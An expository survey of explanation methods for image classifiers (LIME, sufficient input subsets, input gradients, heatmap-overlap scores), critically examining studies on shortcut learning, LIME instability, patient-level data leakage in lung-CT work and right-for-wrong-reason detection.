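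Every student looked at the pictures twice, and no comparison group did so without explanations, so the second look may account for part of the change. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so the results can't show how often explanations would lead people to distrust one. A student who distrusted every classifier after seeing some background highlighted would have done perfectly.

An experiment on text in the same paper shows more clearly what accuracy can miss. Two classifiers sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. One learned from the raw messages and scored 94.0% on test messages. The other learned from messages without many of the words that would not generalise, such as those in the headers, and scored 88.6%. On web pages about the same two subjects, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. Someone choosing by test accuracy would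 have picked the worse classifier, whereas crowd workers who compared the two classifiers' explanations mostly chose the better one. This result may not carry over to images, because a patch of an image, unlike a word, may not have a meaning of its own.

### When patches hide a shortcut

LIME can rate only the patches it starts with. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Sepia is a property of the whole picture, so switching patches on and off cannot explain the label.

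Small features cause trouble too, as Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) found in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*. They used RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned invoices, forms, letters and other documents. Many pages carry an identification code that reveals the class, and earlier researchers had shown that classifiers lose much of their accuracy when the codes are hidden. Telnoff and colleagues explained one network's predictions using both patches of similar neighbouring pixels, made by a standard algorithm called SLIC, and boxes that text-recognition software drew around pieces of text.

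In a manual check of 60 documents, the code was the most important patch in 15 when the patches were text boxes. With SLIC patches, the code ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15 documents, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. SLIC had merged the small code with the surrounding paper, which diluted its effect. An analyst who looked only at the top five patches would have missed the shortcut in those 10 documents. The wolf experiment did not test this weakness, because snow covers much of a photograph.

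### Three lung-scan models that seem to disagree

In the wolf experiment, the researchers knew the classifier's rule in advance. In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, Poudel and Veksler (2026) looked for bad reasons in networks that detect lung cancer, without knowing beforehand what rules the networks used. The networks classified CT slices, which are X-ray cross-sections of the chest. On the test images, a small convolutional network was 97.91% accurate, ResNet50 (first trained on everyday photographs) 98.61%, and a vision transformer 93.75%.

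Poudel and Veksler then measured how strongly each pair of networks agreed, first in their predicted probabilities and then in their LIME maps:

| Pair of networks | Correlation of predictions | Correlation of LIME maps |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network and ResNet50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Small convolutional network and vision transformer | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| ResNet50 and vision transformer | 0.99 | 0.24 |

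They conclude that the networks reach nearly identical diagnoses through "fundamentally different visual reasoning".

The first column of correlations adds little to the argument, because networks that are almost always right must agree with one another whatever they rely on. The value for ResNet50 and the vision transformer, 0.99, is also oddly high. Given the two networks' accuracies, the correlation between their yes-or-no answers could be about 0.9 at most. Their probabilities could correlate more closely, but reaching 0.99 would require the networks to give similar, nearly undecided probabilities on the scans where their answers differed.

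The case for different reasoning therefore rests on the low correlations between the maps.

### How well do two LIME runs on one model agree?

A correlation of 0.25 between two models' maps is hard to interpret without knowing how well two LIME runs on the same model agree, which Poudel and Veksler do not report. They used the same patches for all three networks, which removes one source of disagreement, but LIME still switched patches off at random.

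A standard formula in statistics shows how much this matters. If random variation affects each map independently, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_A \, r_B}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the correlations between repeated runs on model A and on model B. If repeated runs correlated at 0.88, an observed 0.25 would imply a true correlation of 0.28, and the models would indeed rely on different patches. At 0.43, the true correlation would be 0.58. If repeated runs correlated at only 0.25, the two models could have identical true maps.

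Telnoff and colleagues found that the average rank correlation between LIME runs was 0.43 when Quickshift made the patches, as it did in the lung study. The correlation was 0.79 with SLIC and 0.98 with a coarse grid of 16 squares. They also used a ResNet-50, but their images were documents and some of their LIME settings differed, so the 0.43 may not apply to lung scans.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs and compared the 20 most important patches from each run. Even with more than 2,000 altered copies per run, the overlap was about 0.4. (The measure divides the number of patches that two lists share by the number that appear in either, so 0.4 means that about 11 of the 20 were the same.)

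Tan and colleagues trace the problem to the weights. With 20 patches and the default value of $\sigma$, the weighting formula gives a copy with half its patches missing a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Copies with at most one patch missing get larger weights, but random sampling produces only about two of them in every 100,000. Almost none of the copies therefore influence the fit, and the penalty term pushes the coefficients towards zero. LIME became more stable when Tan and colleagues removed the weighting. Poudel and Veksler describe weights based on the same kind of distance but do not give their value of $\sigma$.

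According to *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024), as the number of patches grows, the classifier's output varies less from one random copy to the next, which leaves the linear model with little to learn from.

In *MindfulLIME*, Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar (2025) explained 200 chest X-rays, the medical images closest to the lung scans, ten times each. The explanations changed between runs with all three patch algorithms they tried. Raising the number of copies from 1,000 to 4,000 made the explanations somewhat more stable but did not solve the problem.

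*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) reports a more favourable result. LIME was run ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, with the patches kept fixed. The ranking of the top ten patches was fairly stable, scoring 0.889 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between runs. LIME is therefore not always unstable, and the lung maps may have been more repeatable than the document maps. Running LIME twice on each lung network would have shown whether they were, with little extra work.

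Instability also affects anyone who uses LIME to examine a single low-confidence prediction. In *SLICE*, Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024) show a picture that a network labelled "Egyptian cat" with 45% confidence. Some patches counted in favour of the label in one LIME run and against it in another. If the same happened with the cormorant photograph, a reviewer could conclude from one run that the rocks supported the answer and from the next that they did not.

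Bora and colleagues made the explanations more consistent by discarding patches whose sign kept changing and by blurring patches instead of blacking them out. In *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*, Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the explanations were more consistent but disputed the claim that they were also more faithful, partly because ordinary LIME often overlapped better with the outlined object. That overlap measures plausibility more than faithfulness, so it doesn't settle which method is better. Consistency alone is not enough, since a method that highlighted the centre of every image would be perfectly consistent but reveal nothing about the model.

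### Different evidence can be equally sound

Even if the LIME maps were perfectly repeatable and the three lung networks did rely on different patches, that would not mean any of them was using bad evidence. A tumour might extend over several patches, and one network could respond mainly to its dense centre and another to its ragged edge, in which case both would be using signs of the disease.

Chockler and colleagues found that even a single network can often reach the same answer from either of two separate regions of an image. Two networks can therefore easily give more weight to different regions.

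Poudel and Veksler report that all three networks concentrated on the lungs when they were right. This is consistent with the networks using different but relevant parts of the lungs. They correctly warn that agreement between models does not prove shared reasoning, but disagreement between maps also does not prove that any of the models reasons badly. A more direct test would be to change one feature, such as the chest wall, and see which networks' answers changed.

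### How many errors were there?

Poudel and Veksler also claim that errors are associated with attention outside the lungs. They report that in every wrong prediction, the highlighted patches were mostly outside the lungs, in areas such as the chest wall or the background.

They do not give the number of errors, but it can be estimated from the accuracies. The smallest test set that fits all three figures has 144 images, on which the networks would have made 2, 3 and 9 errors. Some of these 14 errors may involve the same scan. If this estimate is right, the claim about ResNet50 is based on two images. However, the estimate conflicts with the description of the data, which implies a test set of 119 images, a tenth of the 1,190.

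The 14 errors could still reveal a pattern if correct predictions rarely had maps mostly outside the lungs. On 144 images, the three networks would have made 418 correct predictions. If a tenth of these also had maps mostly outside the lungs, a warning based on the maps would catch all 14 errors but also flag 42 correct predictions, so three quarters of the warnings would be false alarms. Poudel and Veksler do not report how many correct predictions had such maps, or explain how they decided whether a map lay inside or outside the lungs.

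Despite the paper's title, the maps that highlight areas outside the lungs come from wrong predictions, which were already counted in the accuracy score. Such maps could be useful as a warning before the true diagnosis is known, but Poudel and Veksler did not check whether confidence scores would have given the same warning. A similar heatmap score for chest X-rays had added almost no information beyond confidence.

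### Slices from the same patient

The high accuracies may have a simpler weakness, which is that the training and test sets may share patients. *The IQ-OTH/NCCD lung cancer dataset* (Alyasriy, 2023) reports that the 1,190 images come from only 110 people, or about 11 slices per person. Slices from one person share the same anatomy and often the same disease. Poudel and Veksler put 80% of the images in the training set and do not mention keeping each patient's slices together. If they split the images at random, nearly every test image had another slice from the same patient in the training set. Even for a test image from a patient with only three slices, the chance that at least one of the other two went into training is 96%.

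Keeping patients apart is difficult with this dataset. *Frequency response compensation to optimize pretrained deep learning models* points out that the public release lacks reliable patient identifiers. A review, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, nevertheless describes a study that did separate the 110 patients. The study's accuracy was between 81.3% and 83.1%, and splitting by slice gave higher figures. The models were different, so the gap between 83% and 98% does not measure the overlap's effect in the lung study, but it is large enough to cast doubt on the 98%.

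Other medical datasets have the same problem. *Are deep learning classification results obtained on CT scans fair and interpretable?* compares lung studies that shuffled all their slices, which reported extremely high accuracies, with studies that separated patients, whose best results were around 75% to 90%. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced 201 test images from a public collection of brain scans to their original patients and found that 192 (95.5%) had another slice from the same patient in the training set.

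A network that recognises a patient from its training data can give the right diagnosis without detecting any disease, and LIME might not reveal this. The shape of the lungs and their blood vessels could identify a patient as well as the chest wall, so LIME's map might highlight only the lungs and look reasonable. Measuring accuracy on patients the network has never seen would be enough to expose the problem.

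## High confidence from a few meaningless pixels

An image classifier can remain correct and very confident after losing almost everything that a person would recognise in a photograph. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, blanked out 95% of the pixels in small photographs. Three networks still classified them almost as accurately as the whole photographs, although people could make out very little. The paper calls this fault overinterpretation: a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. It is much less clear that the networks depend on the same pixels when they are given the whole photograph.

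### Removing pixels one at a time

The method comes from Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels $S$ that keeps the classifier's confidence at or above a chosen threshold $\tau$ when a neutral value replaces all the other pixels:

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

Here $f_c$ is the probability of the predicted class $c$, and $x_S$ is the image with only the pixels in $S$ visible. The neutral value is the average over the dataset.

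There are too many sets of pixels to test them all, so the method starts with the whole image and masks one pixel at a time. At each step it tests the effect of masking each remaining pixel on its own, then permanently masks the one whose loss lowers the confidence least. Once every pixel is masked, it restores them in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches the threshold.

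Suppose an image has five pixels, and the classifier's confidence goes from 0.97 to 0.95, 0.88, 0.93, 0.40 and 0.10 as a search masks them one by one. With a threshold of 0.90, the sufficient subset is the last two pixels masked. If the search had stopped when the confidence first fell below 0.90, it would have kept four. The two-pixel subset is minimal in the sense that masking either pixel would lower the confidence below 0.90, but a different search might find a smaller set.

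CIFAR-10 photographs have 1,024 pixels, so a full search runs the classifier about 525,000 times. An ImageNet picture of 299 by 299 pixels would need about 4 billion runs. For ImageNet, Carter, Jain and colleagues therefore used the gradient

$$\nabla_M f_c\bigl(x \odot (1 - M)\bigr)$$

where $M$ is 1 for masked pixels and 0 for visible ones, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. One calculation estimates how masking each pixel would change the confidence, and the method then masks the 100 pixels that seem least necessary. This takes about 900 steps. The estimates are accurate only for small changes, so the subsets may be larger than necessary, but a final check confirms that they reach the threshold.

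### How little the networks needed

On CIFAR-10, the subsets that preserved 99% confidence contained 22 to 26 pixels on average. In a second experiment, Carter, Jain and colleagues kept the last 5% of pixels to survive the search, about 51 per photograph. They also trained new networks on such reduced photographs alone. The accuracies were as follows:

| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
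|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Whole | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Whole | Random 5% of pixels | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The original networks' average confidence was 1 to 4 percentage points higher on the selected pixels than on the whole photographs. Their accuracy hardly changed, partly because the search keeps pixels that support the network's original answer, right or wrong. It is more surprising that so few pixels were enough to support that answer.

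Four people tried to classify 100 of the reduced photographs. They were right on 19.2% with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. Guessing would give 10%, and people classify about 94% of whole CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The comparison favours the networks, since the search chose pixels to suit them, but it confirms that the selected pixels mean little to people.

The 99% threshold makes the result depend on calibration. After recalibration, ResNet18's average pixel subset grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image. For VGG16, only 23 test photographs reached 99% confidence, down from 9,048, and their average subset covered 8.3% of the image. Carter, Jain and colleagues still found the subsets meaningless.

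On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of an image's pixels to stay at least 90% confident. In a picture of a pizza, those pixels lay mostly on the rim of the plate and the table. In a picture of a giant panda they included bamboo, and in a picture of a traffic light they consisted of sky. Across 1,000 pictures, the pixels were concentrated near the borders.

The location of these pixels depends on the search that found them, so finding them in the background may not mean that the network relies on it. On CIFAR-10, ResNet20's pixels clustered along the bottom edge because the search often had to choose between equally unimportant pixels and did so in a fixed order. When Carter, Jain and colleagues broke these ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre. The gradient method, which produced all the ImageNet subsets, also gave more pixels near the edges on CIFAR-10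 than the original search did. Carter, Jain and colleagues correctly reply that every subset is sufficient whichever search found it, but this does not show that the network relies on the borders when classifying a whole picture.

### Are the patterns really in the dataset?

Carter, Jain and colleagues trained new networks to test whether a network gives confident answers to 51 scattered pixels only because it responds erratically to strange images. A new network would not share the old one's erratic responses, so it could learn to classify new photographs from the selected pixels only if they contained information about the class. It learned to do so almost perfectly. On ImageNet, a new Inception v3 trained on a selected tenth of the pixels reached 71.4%, compared with 77.2% for the original network on whole pictures. The researchers conclude that the patterns are real statistical signals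 in the datasets.

However, the arrangement of the selected pixels may also reveal the old network's prediction. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the shape of a mask can reveal the class even if the visible pixels do not. For example, if the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and an explanation method blanks out the object, a new network can answer correctly by checking which side is blank. The CIFAR-10 experiment could have the same problem, because the search chose the pixels in each test photograph to support the old network's prediction.

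When one network was trained on pixels selected by another, its accuracy came close to that of the network that selected them. ResNet20 was 92.5% accurate when trained on whole photographs, but 94.9% accurate when trained on pixels selected by ResNet18, about the same as ResNet18 itself. VGG16's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.5% when it was trained on ResNet20's pixels. Removing 95% of every photograph should not make a network more accurate, so the simplest explanation is that the selected pixels encoded the stronger network's predictions.

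The patterns also transferred poorly to other networks trained on whole photographs. A second ResNet18, identical except for its random starting weights, correctly classified only 25.8% of the first one's reduced photographs. If both networks had relied on the same signals in the dataset, the second should have classified more of them correctly.

The positions of randomly chosen pixels do not depend on the photograph, so they cannot reveal its class. Newly trained networks still reached 50% to 54% accuracy on a random 5% of CIFAR-10 pixels, so a small number of pixels contains information about the class. On ImageNet, a newly trained Inception v3 reached 64.5% on a random tenth of the pixels, 7 points below its result on the selected tenth. But a tenth of an ImageNet picture is almost 9,000 pixels, which may be enough for a person to recognise the object. Nobody tested people on those pictures,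 so the result does not show that the signals are meaningless.

### Sufficient evidence and evidence used

The tennis player's shorts and the racket were each enough for the label "racket". The 2018 version of the method can find several sufficient subsets by masking the first and searching again until the remaining pixels no longer support the label. If a classifier's output is the larger of two scores, one from the bird and one from the shore, the method finds a separate subset for each, but if the output is the smaller of the two, it finds a single subset that contains both. Carter, Jain and colleagues extracted only one subset per image, so some images may also have had a second subset that a person would recognise.

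Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) raise a more serious objection in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*. They applied the gradient search to a vision transformer, using four random ImageNet pictures and five random labels, including "gibbon" and "shovel". For all 20 combinations of picture and label, they found a subset of the picture's pixels that the network assigned to the random label with more than 90% confidence. Those pixels can hardly explain how the network classified the whole picture.

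Carter, Jain and colleagues distinguish overinterpretation from adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network, because their method leaves the visible pixels unchanged. But choosing which of tens of thousands of pixels to blank out also alters an image, and Chefer and colleagues compare it to an adversarial attack. Their test covers only four pictures and does not show that the CIFAR-10 networks are equally easy to manipulate. Searching for pixel subsets that lead those networks to wrong labels would test this. If the search nearly always succeeded, finding a subset that supports the right label would be weak evidence of why the network chose that label.

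### Blank pixels are not neutral

Removing part of a photograph means replacing it with something else, and a network can respond to the replacement. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a picture of a flatworm. ResNet-50's prediction changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the pattern of black squares. When they did this to many pictures, blacking out half of each at random, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "carton".

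The outline of a masked region can also reveal the object's class. According to *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), covering a pair of sunglasses or an obelisk with a solid colour leaves a shape that helps a network identify the object.

Vision transformers offer a better test because experimenters can leave out patches of an image without replacing them. Jain and colleagues found that a vision transformer's prediction often stayed the same even when large parts of the image were missing. Retraining ResNet-50 on partly blacked-out images also reduced the problem, but the retrained network may use different evidence from the original.

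Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, make the replacement less artificial by filling the hidden areas with a mixture of blurred and distorted copies of the same picture. They then search for a small visible region that preserves the output, and describe the resulting regions as compact and interpretable. However, the blurred copies preserve the rough layout of the scene, so the regions show which details the network needs in addition to that layout and are not sufficient alone.

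### Newer networks and wrong answers

Carter, Jain and colleagues also found unrecognisable pixel subsets with one vision transformer, but they gave only examples. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. They searched for a small set of pixels that still produced the same top label, whatever the confidence. The average set covered 5.4% of the picture for EVA Giant, a vision transformer with a billion parameters, and 23% to 25% for three Inception networks.

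Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, but also that set size seems to indicate how well a network classifies images with parts blanked out. EVA may do this well simply because its training included images with masked parts. Kelly and colleagues also note that in earlier tests their search tool nearly always found pixels on the labelled object or overlapping it. This is another reason to doubt that the border pixels found by the gradient search show what a network normally uses.

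The sets from different networks overlapped little. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, EVA Giant and the best Inception network scored 0.14. This is partly because their sets differ in size. Even if EVA's smaller set lay entirely inside Inception's, the score would be only about 0.38.

Subset size might help identify wrong answers, but the studies disagree on whether wrong answers have smaller or larger subsets. Carter, Jain and colleagues found smaller subsets for wrong answers than for right ones on CIFAR-10. The wrong answers' lower confidence does not explain this, because it should have made their subsets larger. Kelly and colleagues found larger sets for wrong answers, by about 2.6% of the picture's area. Wu and colleagues' explanations for handwritten digits were also larger for wrong answers. These studies use different definitions and searches, so a threshold based on one would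 not transfer to another. Neither Carter, Jain and colleagues nor Kelly and colleagues tested whether adding subset size to confidence improves error detection.

### Attempts to reduce overinterpretation

The first of two remedies Carter, Jain and colleagues tried was an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks. Five ResNet18 networks together reached 96.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% for one, and needed larger subsets of pixels to stay confident. The researchers treat larger subsets as a sign of less overinterpretation because people recognise more when more pixels are visible. But an ensemble would need more pixels in any case, because the subset has to produce high confidence across several networks that respond to different patterns.

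The second remedy was input dropout, which blanks out a random 20% of the pixels during both training and testing. It also led to larger subsets. ResNet18's accuracy fell by about 1 point on ordinary photographs, but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar faults. The gain on degraded photographs is better evidence of an improvement than the larger subsets are, because it does not depend on the subset method.

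Better training data might address the cause. In MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, Carter suggests collecting images under more controlled conditions, for example with objects against uninformative backgrounds. This would remove signals in the background but not meaningless patterns on the object.

Chefer and colleagues reject sufficient subsets as evidence of what a network uses, but they did find signs that vision transformers rely too much on backgrounds. They briefly retrained seven networks on 1,500 pictures with the objects outlined, so that the networks' heatmaps covered more of the object and less of the background. Average accuracy fell by 0.8 points on ImageNet but rose by 5.0 points on ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects against varied backgrounds and from unusual angles.

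## Digits with a coloured square: scoring heatmaps against what people would look at

On chest X-rays, measuring how strongly heatmaps concentrated on the chest did little to flag wrong answers. But a similar score, averaged over many images in which people have marked the object, can help find classifiers that give right answers for the wrong reason. In a 2024 experiment with handwritten digits, this average clearly separated two classifiers that were both about 98% accurate or better, one of which relied mostly on a coloured square in the corner.

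### Input gradients

The digit experiment used one of the simplest kinds of heatmap, the input gradient. It measures how much the classifier's output would change if a single pixel changed slightly:

$$G_i = \left|\frac{\partial \hat{y}_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the output for class $c$. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the probability of "7" from 0.900 to 0.902, the gradient at that pixel is 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient at every pixel, whereas LIME has to run the classifier on many altered copies of the image.

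A large gradient at a pixel means that the output is sensitive to that pixel, but the pixel need not be part of the object. An empty pixel beside a 1 can have a large gradient because a stroke there would make the 1 look like a 7. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) reports this effect on digits, and also that gradients can be small across the whole image when the classifier is far from changing its answer.

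### Four scores for one heatmap

The table below shows an invented heatmap for a four-by-four-pixel picture of a 7. The digit covers the four pixels in bold, and a coloured square covers the top-left pixel.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Row 2 | 0.1 | **0.2** | **0.7** | 0.0 |
| Row 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | **0.6** | 0.1 |
| Row 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | **0.2** | 0.0 |

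Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, compare two sets of pixels: $G$, which people have marked as the object, and $S$, which the heatmap highlights. Finding $S$ requires a cut-off. For gradients, they use the heatmap's mean plus one standard deviation, which is 0.46 here, so $S$ contains the square and two pixels of the digit. They then compute three scores:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|} \qquad \text{ground truth coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|} \qquad \text{saliency coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

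IoU (intersection over union) measures how similar the two sets are. They share two of the five pixels that belong to either set, so the IoU is 0.4. Ground truth coverage is the share of the object that the heatmap highlights, which is 2/4, or 0.5. Saliency coverage is the share of the highlighted area that lies on the object, which is 2/3, or 0.67.

The pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), uses only the heatmap's brightest pixel. A heatmap scores 1 if that pixel lies on the object and 0 otherwise. In the example, the brightest pixel is on the coloured square, so the score is 0, even though most of the highlighted area is on the digit.

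The 2016 paper used the pointing game to test a heatmap method, so a miss counted as a fault in the heatmap. Anyone who uses the game to test a classifier must instead assume that the heatmap is faithful. It is impossible to tell from a low score alone whether the heatmap or the classifier is at fault.

### Finding correct answers with misplaced heatmaps

Boggust and colleagues combine their scores with whether the answer was correct and obtain eight patterns. Four of them concern correct predictions:

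| Pattern | Scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | High IoU | Almost the whole trailer truck |
| Sufficient subset | High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Only the tyre of a tractor |
| Sufficient context | Low IoU | A helmet, for "snowmobile" |
| Context dependent | High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | A streetcar and its tracks |

To find predictions that may be right for the wrong reason, an analyst can sort the correct ones by saliency coverage and inspect the lowest, where the heatmap falls mostly outside the object. IoU is less suitable because it is also low when the heatmap highlights only a small part of a large object. If an object covers 100 pixels and the heatmap highlights five of them and nothing else, IoU is 0.05 but saliency coverage is 1. Also filtering for low confidence would pick out cases like the cormorant on the rocks.

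Boggust and colleagues tried their patterns with a dermatologist, who spent 30 minutes examining a network that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. The heatmaps came from LIME, and the marked regions were outlines of the lesions. The "sufficient context" group contained correct "benign" predictions whose heatmaps highlighted artefacts in the photographs. These artefacts occurred only in benign images, so the network could use them to score well on this dataset but not in a clinic. The dermatologist was willing to overlook a few such cases but said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many there were.

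This is one person's opinion, and nobody removed the artefacts to check whether the predictions changed. LIME explanations can also vary between runs. Sorting was still useful, because a random selection of images might not have revealed how often the problem occurred.

The dermatologist also saw correct predictions whose heatmaps included skin around the lesion and found them interesting rather than worrying, because cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge. An overlap score would count that skin as an error. Venugopal et al. (2020) add a second check for such cases. When a chest X-ray classifier correctly reports consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) but its explanation misses the area a radiologist marked, a radiologist considers whether the highlighted area makes medical sense. The case counts as an "explainability failure" only if the highlighted area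 does not. Venugopal et al. give the example of a brain scan in which a heatmap highlights a blocked blood vessel instead of the damage it caused.

One system detected consolidation in 90 of the 157 X-rays that showed it, and 2 of those detections (2.2%) were explainability failures. The other detected it in 120 of the same X-rays, with 16 failures (13.3%). The more sensitive system therefore gave more correct answers without a sensible explanation. However, the comparison is uneven. In the system with fewer failures, one part was built to locate abnormalities and drew the boxes used as explanations, while a separate part classified the image. Well-placed boxes are therefore weak evidence of what its classifier used.

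### The digit experiment

In an early version of the digit test, Ross and colleagues added a small grey patch to a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The patch's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network was 99.6% accurate in training and 55% accurate on the test. Another network reached 96% on the test without the patches. Gradients and LIME both showed that the patch had led the first network to misclassify a 7 as a 3.

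In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024) turned this kind of inspection into a measurement. They put a coloured square, five pixels wide, in the top left corner of every digit image. In one version of the dataset, each digit had its own colour (red for 0, orange for 1 and so on), and in the other the colours were random. They trained one network on each version, here called the colour model and the digit model respectively. They then averaged each network's overlap scores over a test set and called the result explanation alignment.

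| | Digit model | Colour model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, colours match digits | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy, colours random | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Brightest pixel on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Average IoU with the digit | 0.294 | 0.087 |
| Brightest pixel on the square | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Average IoU with the square | 0.001 | 0.222 |

The digit scores come from images with matching colours, and the square scores from images with random colours. Someone who had only the images with matching colours would have chosen the colour model because its accuracy was higher. Heatmaps of those same images would have given them a reason to reject it, even if nobody had suspected the square. The drop in accuracy to 46.1% with random colours confirms that rejecting it would have been right.

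The difference between 69.9% and 4.8% is large enough to see in a few images. In 20 images, the heatmap's brightest pixel would fall on the digit about 14 times for the digit model and about once for the colour model.

But the digit model's heatmaps also missed the digit in 30% of images, although random colours did not affect its accuracy. Many of these misses may be harmless, since a gradient can be largest at an empty pixel where an extra stroke would change the answer. Because of these misses, the pointing game is a poor way to flag individual predictions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 predictions depend on a coloured square, and heatmaps miss the digit as often as they did for the two models. Flagging every miss would catch about 48 of the 50 but would also flag 286 of the 950 sound predictions, so six out of seven warnings would be false alarms.

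The colour model's heatmaps also exaggerate how completely it relied on the square. A network that used only the colour would be right on 10% of the images with random colours, because one in ten colours would match the digit by chance. The colour model was right on 46.1%, so on at least 36% of the images it gave the correct digit even though the colour indicated another one. The brightest pixel was on the square in 93.7% of all the random-colour images, so at least about 30% had both a heatmap that peaked on the square and a correct answer that contradicted the colour. The brightest pixel is therefore an unreliable guide to which feature decided a particular prediction. This does not make the gradients wrong, because changing the square might still have changed the answer.

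### Which part of a smile counts?

A digit has clear edges, but in many tasks the proper evidence is harder to locate. Bang and colleagues also trained two networks to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities. In the biased training set, nearly all the people with black hair were smiling and nearly all those with blond hair were not. In the unbiased set, smiles were equally common with both hair colours. On a test set with a similar but weaker link between hair colour and smiling, the biased network scored 93.6% and the unbiased one 91.8%. On balanced images, the biased network fell to 66.2%, while the unbiased one scored 92.4%.

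The biased network's Grad-CAM maps never peaked on the mouth, which was a correct warning. But the unbiased network's maps peaked there in only 26.3% of images, which would also have looked alarming without the biased network for comparison.

Bang and colleagues then trained three more networks on the balanced photographs and compared their heatmaps with several parts of the face:

| Network | Accuracy | Peak on mouth | Peak on nose | Peak on hair |
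|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 0.2% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 0.2% |

Network B did almost as badly on the mouth test as the biased network, although its training data had no link between hair and smiles, so the test would have wrongly flagged it as biased. Bang and colleagues point out that a smile also changes the rest of the face, so other features can be valid evidence. If all of the skin counts, the three networks with reported scores are above 99%. The biased network's score is not reported, so it is unclear whether this looser test would still have detected its bias.

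Hair labels would also have revealed the problem, because the biased network's accuracy was only 15% and 47% on the two rare combinations of hair and expression. The overlap score does not need those labels, but someone has to decide which part of the face is acceptable evidence and mark it.

### 195 ImageNet models

Bang and colleagues also computed these scores for 195 ImageNet classifiers, using boxes people had drawn around the labelled objects. Average IoU depended heavily on the heatmap method, ranging from 0 to 0.2 with input gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. With input gradients, vision transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, at least partly because their gradient maps consist of rectangular blocks. Comparing two classifiers' scores is therefore meaningful only if the classifiers have similar designs and the heatmaps come from the same method. The choice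 between IoU and the pointing game mattered less, since the two ranked the classifiers similarly (rank correlation 0.90).

Less accurate classifiers sometimes had better heatmap scores than more accurate ones. The brightest heatmap pixel fell inside the box in 78% of images for a small network with 63% accuracy, but in only 45% for a much larger network with 85% accuracy. Bang and colleagues suggest that the small network benefited because many of the boxes were large, which made them easy to hit even with an unfocused heatmap.

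They had expected classifiers with better-placed heatmaps to adapt more easily to a new task, but found no correlation between heatmap placement and accuracy on CIFAR-100 after training on one example per class. They caution that this result may not be very informative, because CIFAR-100 pictures are small and usually contain a single object.

### Shortcuts that an overlap score misses

An overlap score can detect only shortcuts that lie outside the marked region. Bang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises apples by their red colour because every apple in its training data was red. Its heatmaps would fall on the apple and score well, but the classifier might fail on a green apple. Likewise, a heatmap on the tractor's tyre would fall inside the marked region, whether or not a tyre is enough to identify a tractor. Like LIME, the score also has trouble with a tint over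 the whole photograph.

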